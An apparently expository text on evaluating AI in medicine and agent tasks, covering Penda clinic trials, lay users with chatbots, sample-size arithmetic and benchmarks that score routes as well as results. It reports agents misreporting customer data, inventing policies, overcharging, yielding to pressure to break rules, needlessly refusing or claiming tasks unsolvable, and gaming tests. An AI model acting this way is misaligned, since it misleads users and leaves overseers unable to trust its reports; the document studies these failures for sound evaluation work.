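*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, though the visits reported for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had already audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool. For the study, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on five-point scales, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then rated the notes with the same instructions. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it.

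| Part of the visit | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative figures. The physicians' ratings imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35 to 29 per cent.

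The models found larger gains than the physicians in most rows, although they seemed to be good graders by the usual test of agreement with experts. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance). For errors in the history, the models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. A judge can agree well with experts on single notes and still favour one group of notes over another. Korom and colleagues suggest this may have happened here because a language model was already assessing the notes inside AI Consult, so clinicians who used the tool may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge to compare two systems should therefore check its agreement with experts separately for each system.

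Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients did not respond, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

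### A trial that followed patients for 14 days

The main measure in a second study was how patients fared. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only 90 of them.

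The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event. Safety events included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so the outcome measure included some judgements about process. Two family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

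Physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The table gives the main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio, tool against no tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
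| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Incorrect antimalarial prescribing | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The notes were clearly better, but the trial did not find a difference in prescribing or treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 analysed patients whose officer had the tool (2.2 per cent) and for 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0 per cent).

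### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Patients did slightly worse with the tool in the raw count, with an odds ratio of 1.08, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 points towards a benefit. The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and officer, which were unevenly split between the groups with and without the tool. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

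If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance can reverse the overall result. The patient numbers below come from the trial, but the failure rates are invented.

| Clinic | Patients with tool | Failure rate with tool | Patients without tool | Failure rate without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 3.0% | 401 | 4.0% |
| Pipeline | 90 | 0.75% | 585 | 1.0% |
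| Both together | 1,178 | 2.8% | 986 | 2.2% |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients who had it attended the clinic where failures were common. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Differences between officers may also have contributed, since an officer with many patients and many failures has a lot of influence on the raw count and less on the adjusted model.

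The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the reversal deserves little weight, and neither figure establishes a benefit or a harm. A rough interval for the raw ratio, ignoring the grouping of patients by officer, runs from 0.81 to 1.43 and overlaps most of the adjusted interval.

Hospital rankings have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Use and misuse of process and outcome data* (2004), Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues argued that differences in hospitals' death rates reflect chance and case mix (how ill the patients were to begin with) as well as the quality of care. Adjusting for case mix can correct only for recorded differences between patients. They concluded that outside bodies should not judge hospitals by league tables of outcomes, though they thought outcome data useful for research and for tracking trends within one hospital.

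The same caution applies when comparing two assistants by what happened to their users. If one assistant is free and the other comes with private health insurance, their users will differ in income, illness and access to doctors. Randomly assigning users to the assistants removes such differences on average. Random assignment works less well with a small number of groups, such as the 103 officers in the Penda trial.

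### Did the care improve, or only the notes?

One explanation for the trial's results is that AI Consult improved officers' notes more than their care. Officers could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better note could partly contain the model's own words. In the earlier study, notes by clinicians with the tool were also longer, at about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 for those without it. Errors fell most in the patient history, where a clinician who asks a question but doesn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked.

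Agweyu and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the tool improved care as well as documentation, citing better diagnostic reasoning and treatment planning. That evidence comes from ratings of the notes, so it can't by itself rule out that only the notes improved.

Other findings suggest that some decisions did change. In the 2025 study, physicians found that clinicians with the tool prescribed fewer wrong medicines, and a prescription in the record usually means the medicine was actually ordered. In the trial, officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics that cost about 15 cents less per patient, although the researchers added this analysis afterwards. The prescribing comparisons in the table above were too small to show whether decisions changed. For example, the antimalarial result is based on 7 incorrect prescriptions without the tool and 6 with it.

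Good advice often had only a partial effect. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5 per cent and partly followed another 57.3 per cent. The panel considered the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6 per cent of the cases.

Early in the 2025 study, Penda shadowed clinicians at every clinic to see how they used the tool. But neither study used observation to compare care with and without the tool, which would have been the most direct test. For example, unannounced actors posing as patients could have reported whether officers with the tool asked more questions or only recorded more answers.

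Another explanation is that decisions improved but most patients would have recovered anyway. About 60 per cent of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up even after imperfect treatment. For a long-term condition such as high blood pressure, a new diagnosis may prevent a stroke years later, but it will hardly change how someone feels after 14 days.

In 2025, physicians found 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented errors as often in serious cases as in minor ones, it would also prevent 12.7 per cent of failures, lowering the failure rate from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. Some failures surely have nothing to do with errors, so the effect would be even smaller. The trial had almost no chance of detecting a change of that size.

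### How many people an outcome study needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80 per cent power).

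For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, the expression in square brackets is about 0.0344. Dividing by 0.005 squared gives 1,375, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 10,800 people in each group.

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 |
| 50% to 42% | 600 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients in each group. The formula also treats patients as independent, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the formula's result by 1.5, which would raise 10,800 to about 16,200. Later simulations showed that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

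The last row of the table resembles the fall in treatment errors in the 2025 study, from about 57 to 49 per cent. A few hundred notes from each group can be enough to detect a change of that size. The clear result from ratings of notes is therefore consistent with the unclear result from patients' recovery, and the difference would exist even if the tool helped patients exactly as much as the notes suggest.

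So the trial was too small to tell whether the tool led to better decisions that modestly helped patients or only improved the notes. The tool's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a very large benefit is unlikely, at least among short-term outcomes in a clinic network that already audited its staff regularly. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

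In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) used trials of heart-attack treatments to estimate how much hospitals' death rates could differ because some hospitals used the treatments less. They found that measuring the use of treatments, a process measure, could reveal differences that death rates would miss even with three years of data combined.

Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 10 to 8 per cent, and one hospital gives it to 90 per cent of eligible patients while another gives it to 70 per cent. About 60 patients from each hospital would be enough to detect the difference in treatment. The death rates would be 8.2 and 8.6 per cent, and detecting that difference would take about 75,000 patients from each hospital.

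This works because trials have already shown that the drug saves lives. Few rubric criteria for AI conversations have such evidence behind them. Evaluators need outcome studies to establish which criteria matter, and after that they can use those criteria for most routine evaluations.

### What people take away from a conversation

AI Consult's advice reached patients through a trained officer. When a member of the public uses a chatbot directly, more can go wrong between the advice and what the person does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK.

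Each participant received a medical scenario, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to decide what care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. Doctors had agreed in advance on the right course of action and listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

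When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and the conversations show where the information was lost.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
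| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what people left out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary facts, and in 9 of those the participant never supplied the rest. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

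Participants also failed to use some of the models' correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 38.7 per cent correct, so participants could not pick out the good suggestions. A rubric that gave a point for mentioning a relevant condition would pass about 69 per cent of these conversations, at least twice the share of people who finished with a correct answer. A stricter criterion could require the assistant to say which condition is most likely or most urgent, and to check that the person has understood.

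The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Reading the transcripts could not have shown either result, because both depend on what similar people did without the assistant.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real ones. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated users were no more likely to be easy for real ones. The simulation therefore overestimated how well people would do and was a poor guide to which scenarios they would find hard.

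The participants were not ill, and their final answers show what they understood rather than whether they would have recovered. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to follow the advice. Even so, the participants' answers are closer to an outcome than a transcript is.

It also used old models, with data collected between August and October 2024. Researchers have tested much newer ones, but mostly on scripts. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and tested whether the style of a patient's wording affects the diagnosis. The patient's words came from a script, whereas many of Bean's participants failed at the step of choosing what to say. Even without users, results can depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability,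 shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six models underestimated the urgency of four clear emergencies in 16.7 to 50.0 per cent of responses, depending on the question format.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Bean's experiment with the leading models of late 2026. A larger trial on the same subject, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, so it also predates those models. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, which would reduce both kinds of loss. Their higher scores working alone don't establish this, because the 2024 models already scored close to 95 per cent that way.

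In a study at a Boston clinic, a Google chatbot talked to 98 patients up to five days before their appointments. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that in more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions matched the diagnosis doctors eventually confirmed. The confirmed diagnosis allows the suggestions to be checked against something outside the conversation. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off for having used the chatbot.

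### Users' ratings and clinicians' ratings

Asking users what they thought is much easier than following them for weeks. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) collected users' opinions, clinicians' ratings of transcripts and reports of what happened later. Their assistant, built at Google, helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions. The control group used a chatbot with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without detailed instructions for preparing a visit. In all, 802 US adults held 866 conversations.

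| Measure | Number rated or reported | Structured assistant | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User felt prepared | 460 conversations | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Clinician rated every step comprehensive | 272 transcripts | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinician rated every step safe | 272 transcripts | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Visit matched expectations | 59 people | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| User raised the prepared topics | 59 people | 71.7% | 69.2% |

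Users and clinicians both preferred the structured assistant, and the small difference in safety could be due to chance. But Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the users' answers and any of the clinicians' ratings for the same conversations. They conclude that users' satisfaction can't be used to measure clinical quality.

That advice is sensible, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The study tested whether any correlation exceeded 0.30, a moderate level, so a weaker relationship would not have counted. Clinicians also gave most conversations high marks for safety, which left little variation for users' opinions to correlate with. The study therefore doesn't prove that users' opinions and clinicians' ratings are unrelated, but it also gives no reason to use one in place of the other.

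Users' reports of their actual visits are the most relevant evidence about whether the preparation worked, but there were very few. Two weeks after their conversations, 95 users answered a survey. Of these, 59 had seen a clinician, and only 13 of those had used the control chatbot. The study would have needed about 360 people in each group who had seen a clinician to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the difference in users' expectations (69.2 against 78.3 per cent).

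Dropout earlier in the study affects the other measures too. About 42 per cent of the conversations ended before the user completed the preparation, and clinicians rated only completed ones. If people left because the assistant kept repeating its questions, the clinicians never saw their transcripts. The share who left was similar in both groups, so this probably didn't distort the comparison much, but the high marks apply only to conversations that people chose to finish.

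### Choosing an outcome for the asthma conversation

The outcome an evaluator measures should be common enough to measure and close enough to the decision that the assistant could plausibly affect it. Hospital admission is too rare to be useful in the asthma example. Two weeks after the conversation, the evaluator could ask how many days in the past week the person used their inhaler, whether they could pay for it and how often they woke up coughing. If the assistant used tools, the evaluator may also be able to check the result, such as whether a prescription request reached the pharmacy.

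Suppose half of the current assistant's users are still not taking their inhaler daily after two weeks, and the evaluator hopes a version that asks about cost will lower this to 42 per cent. By the formula above, the study needs about 600 answers for each version. If 40 per cent of people respond, as in Penda's routine calls, the evaluator must enrol 1,500 for each. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't, so repeated calls, which the Penda trial made, are worth paying for. The evaluator should assign users to the two versions at random and follow up everyone, including those who left halfway through the conversation.

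A seemingly better outcome can also follow worse care. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An evaluator who counted further visits as failures would have rated the inappropriate prescriptions as better. The same measure would mislead in the asthma case, because someone who can't afford an inhaler may not be able to afford another appointment.

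## Score the result and the route together

When an agent works on a database, a program can check the end state in seconds, without the delay and noise of following up patients. But an agent that reaches the correct end state may still have decided badly. It may have skipped a check, told the customer something false or reached the right state by luck.

Suppose an airline customer with a delayed flight insists that she is a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a note that calls her a Gold member. The test requires the agent to look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, so the agent gets full marks. A colleague who trusts the note could give her compensation she isn't entitled to.

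### Correct results with violations behind them

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes this run and calls it a corrupt success, because the agent reached the correct end state but broke a rule on the way. In a false success, the agent claims a result it did not achieve. Advani points out that a run therefore cannot be both.

Cao and his co-authors tested three models as agents on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. Each agent attempted each task four times, with another model playing the customer. A GPT-5 judge then read the full transcript, the company's policy and the expected solution, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of six checks. The examples come from the airline runs.

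| Check | What fails it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | An action the rules forbid | Offering a $100 certificate to a customer who did not qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | A false statement about the rules | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | A mismatch between words and actions | Agreeing to transfer a customer, then not doing it |
| Data faithfulness | Invented or misreported data | Quoting a total of $282 when the records implied $542 |
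| Intent adherence | Ignoring what the user wants | Charging $209 after the user agreed to $69 |
| Question fulfilment | Leaving a question unanswered | Transferring a customer who was waiting for an answer |

A run counts as a success only if its result is correct and it passes all six checks.

| Agent and domain | Correct result | Correct and passed all six checks | Share of correct results that failed a check |
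|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on results alone but lower once violations counted. Counting violations reduced consistency even more. GPT-5 got the correct result on all four attempts for 58 per cent of retail tasks, but did so without any violation for only 24 per cent.

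These percentages depend on the number of checks. An agent that passes each check 95 per cent of the time, independently, will fail at least one of six in about 26 per cent of runs, which is close to GPT-5's figure. The checks also treat all violations alike. Telling a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades, disqualifies a run, and so does overcharging the customer by $140. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they pose.

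The judge is a more serious concern, since Advani found that judge models often accept confident claims of completion. This judge had an easier task, because it had the policy and the expected solution and looked for specific contradictions. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed 94 to 95 per cent. But they did not report how many violations it missed in the runs it passed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and a model that misreads a policy when acting as the agent may misread it the same way when judging. GPT-5's lead over the other two agents is therefore less certain than the finding that all three had many corrupt successes.

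Some runs passed by accident. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent correctly refused and later offered her a new flight at an accurate price. She accepted, but her message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got to book the flight. The run passed because the test required the database to be unchanged. It would have failed if the agent had made the booking, even though the airline's policy allowed it.

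### Counting sound successes

A two-by-two table keeps the result and the route separate. In this invented example, an agent handles 100 refund requests.

| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong result | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The agent would score 80 per cent on results alone, but 30 of its correct results involved a violation, which leaves 50 correct results without one. A rival agent with 70 correct results, five of them with a violation, would score lower on results alone but have 65 correct results without a violation.

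The 12 wrong results without a violation need a different remedy from the 30 corrupt successes. The agent may have relied on a faulty record, like the surgeon misled by the pathologist's reports. Or the expected answer may be wrong. Adding more rules to the agent's instructions would fix neither problem.

The count of 50 depends on how accurately the judge finds violations. Suppose 95 per cent of its 30 flags are right, but it finds only three quarters of the violations. The real number of corrupt successes is then 38 (30 × 0.95 ÷ 0.75), which leaves 42 sound ones. To estimate how many violations the judge misses, a person has to read some of the successes it did not flag.

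### Right verdicts from poor investigations

In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same separation to medical audit. They gave 16 AI systems 750 cases from the anonymised records of a US hospital. Each case came with a question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searched the record with logged tools, then answered yes or no, or reported that data were missing or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

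Clinicians had written a list of required actions and prohibited shortcuts for each type of question. One such shortcut is treating a procedure's order time as the time it took place. A GPT-5.5 judge compared each system's report and tool log with the list. "Defect-free accuracy" counts a verdict only if it is correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut. A separate process score gives credit for required actions and subtracts points for shortcuts. The table shows six of the 16 systems.

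| System | Correct verdicts | Correct, no prohibited shortcut | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 65.9% |

Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points across the 16 systems when correct verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut were counted as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within four points of the leader on verdicts alone, but about one in five of its correct verdicts involved such a shortcut. When the record could not settle the question, the systems still answered yes or no in 21 to 55 per cent of cases.

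One patient had cirrhosis, confusion caused by liver failure, and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the record could not show whether it was infected, and the correct answer was that data were missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, seven of them after ruling out infection without a test result. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that a needed investigation had not been done, yet it still answered "no".

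Three systems gave the correct verdict, but the judge found none of the five required actions in their reports or logs. They also took no prohibited shortcuts, so they get full credit under the definition of defect-free accuracy. A measure based only on prohibited shortcuts can pass a system that barely investigated. To catch such cases, the evaluator also needs to set a minimum for the required actions.

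The exact ranking of the leading systems deserves little weight. The reference verdicts came mostly from a vote among three models, including GPT-5.5, which was also the main judge and the most accurate system. Clinicians agreed with 64 of 70 sampled verdicts, but they worked from the models' reports rather than searching the records themselves. The drop within each system is more trustworthy because it comes from scoring the same runs against the same reference verdicts.

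Repeating a case can help show whether a correct verdict was lucky. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. The share of cases that a system got right every time was 8 to 13 percentage points below its average accuracy. But the systems also gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, so consistency doesn't prove that a method is good.

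### What logs reveal about a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the general case for reading the route. People who rely on a benchmark score assume that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do the work safely. Any of these assumptions can fail without changing the score. An agent may have passed by finding the answer online, or failed because a tool was broken. An agent that fails through a syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

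They tested their argument on tau-bench's airline tasks, using runs by 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often, and used what they learned to write instructions for judge models. They also checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In some, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. In others, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, or the database or grading was wrong.

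Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. These figures imply that agents consistently solved less than 2 per cent of the faulty tasks. The faults therefore mostly caused reasonable work to be marked as failure, while Cao's corrupt successes made scores too high. An evaluator who corrects only one of these errors may make the scores less accurate.

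The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had solved about the same share of tasks.

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar findings from cybersecurity tests. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models attempting 71 tasks. One agent refused to comply in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30 per cent. Several gave up easily, and in about 30 per cent of their messages they said, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to call one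 every time.

Refusals lower an agent's pass rate without showing that it lacks the skill. If an agent refuses 10 per cent of its tasks and solves half of the rest, its pass rate is 45 per cent overall and 50 per cent on the tasks it attempts. The lower figure is more useful for judging how well the agent works as supplied, and the higher one for judging what it could do if an attacker got round the refusals.

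Log analysis usually needs a judge model too, so it could repeat the errors it is meant to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible, but they still recommend testing the judge against human labels on logs not used to write its instructions. They also advise counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat mostly in runs they fail anyway, cheating isn't inflating the score much.

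### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to suit grading by results because a program can run the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects. A patch (a proposed change to the code) passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR examined whether the projects' maintainers would also accept the passing patches.

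METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR divided AI approval rates by this figure, so an AI system with 34 per cent of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

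The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. Newer models have been tested more strictly on FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, describe in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They built it with more than 20 maintainers, who listed the faults that would make them reject a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. Stronger models have come out since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

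One task asked for a single function to handle every warning message. For long warnings, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical to the approved solution's, so a test of the output would pass both. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, each long warning would be split between two places.

This fault is in the code the agent delivered, not in how the agent wrote it. The remedy is to check the result more fully, and reading the agent's log would add little.

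A maintainer's decision isn't a perfect check either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 9 of 30 merged fixes that agents wrote for slow code brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Rejection is just as hard to interpret. Of the 306 rejected fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3 per cent had been inactive for a long time and 5.9 per cent had been superseded by other work.

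### When the result is enough

Anthropic advises developers against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, so it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Defenders of this view also say that "a win is a win" and that an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability.

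Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that worked once may not work in a slightly different setting. Their answer is persuasive for benchmarks but less so when the run is the actual job, since someone who needed a file converted has the file. Even then, any false statement the agent made or folder it deleted is part of the result for that person.

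Grading only the result can also penalise valid alternatives. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the test's designers had expected, but failed the test as written. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change. To address this, FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the tests to details such as the function names an agent chose.

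Scoring the result is enough when the check covers everything people need from the work, a guess is unlikely to pass it, and no step on the way can harm anyone. For example, a formal proof that a proof checker accepts is valid however the agent found it. The route needs its own score when someone is entitled to a particular step, such as being asked before they are charged, or when a lucky guess would pass the check. It also needs one when a step can do harm that the end state doesn't show, such as reading out a customer's address to a stranger. With advice, the evaluator can judge only the route and the advice itself until someone follows up with the user.

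Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund includes required steps, such as verifying the customer's identity. The danger Anthropic warns about comes mostly from writing these requirements as a fixed list of tool calls. A requirement like "The customer's identity must be established before the agent discusses the order" protects the customer just as well and allows different methods.

FrontierCode tests its criteria by writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and a deliberately bad one that tries to pass. Criteria for a route can be tested the same way. For the refund, the unusual but proper run might have a customer who is already logged in, so the agent never calls the identity tool. In the bad run, the agent might read the order history to someone it hasn't identified, then refund the right amount to the right card.

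## Review single cases

Criteria for judging an assistant's result or the steps it took catch only the faults that their writers foresaw. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Leeds on Friday morning, and mentions that she is going to a funeral there at eleven. The assistant finds the lowest fare, confirms the price before charging her card, books the right day and reports the booking accurately, but the flight lands at 10.40, which leaves her only twenty minutes to get to the funeral.

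In case-level review, a qualified person judges one whole case, using evidence from outside the transcript where they can get it, and gives weight to whatever turns out to matter. That may be something a rubric doesn't list. A rubric for travel bookings, for example, is unlikely to include "arrives in time for the funeral". A general item such as "meets the user's needs" would cover it, but a grader applying that item is judging the case rather than checking a list, which case-level review does openly.

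### Death rates and single deaths

Totals can also hide what happened in single cases. The standardised mortality ratio for an English hospital compares the number of patients who died with the number predicted from its mix of patients. A ratio of 100 means as many patients died as predicted. In 2013 an official review investigated 14 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) because their ratios were persistently high. It then called for a study of whether trusts with high ratios had more avoidable deaths.

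Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, took 100 deaths at random from each of 34 trusts and had experienced doctors read the records. The doctors first decided whether a problem in care had contributed to the death. If it had, they rated the chance that better care would have prevented it, and the researchers counted the death as avoidable if that chance was above 50 per cent. Of the 3,400 deaths, 123 (3.6 per cent) met this standard. A trust whose mortality ratio was 10 points higher had, on average, only 0.3 percentage points more avoidable deaths, and the data were compatible with a range from 0.2 points fewer to 0.7 points more.

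More than 96 per cent of deaths fall outside the definition, so a hospital's total depends mostly on other things, such as how ill its patients were. The doctors agreed with each other only moderately, so Hogan and colleagues don't treat the reviews as the truth, and the result can't prove the ratio wrong and the reviewers right. But a reviewer can tell a hospital which diagnosis was missed, which helps it decide what to change in a way that a ratio of 115 can't.

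The share of an assistant's users who return with the same question within a week is a similar aggregate measure. Some return because the answer was bad, but others have lost the page or want reassurance. If the second group is much larger, a fall in the share is weak evidence that the answers have improved.

### Three ways to review a record

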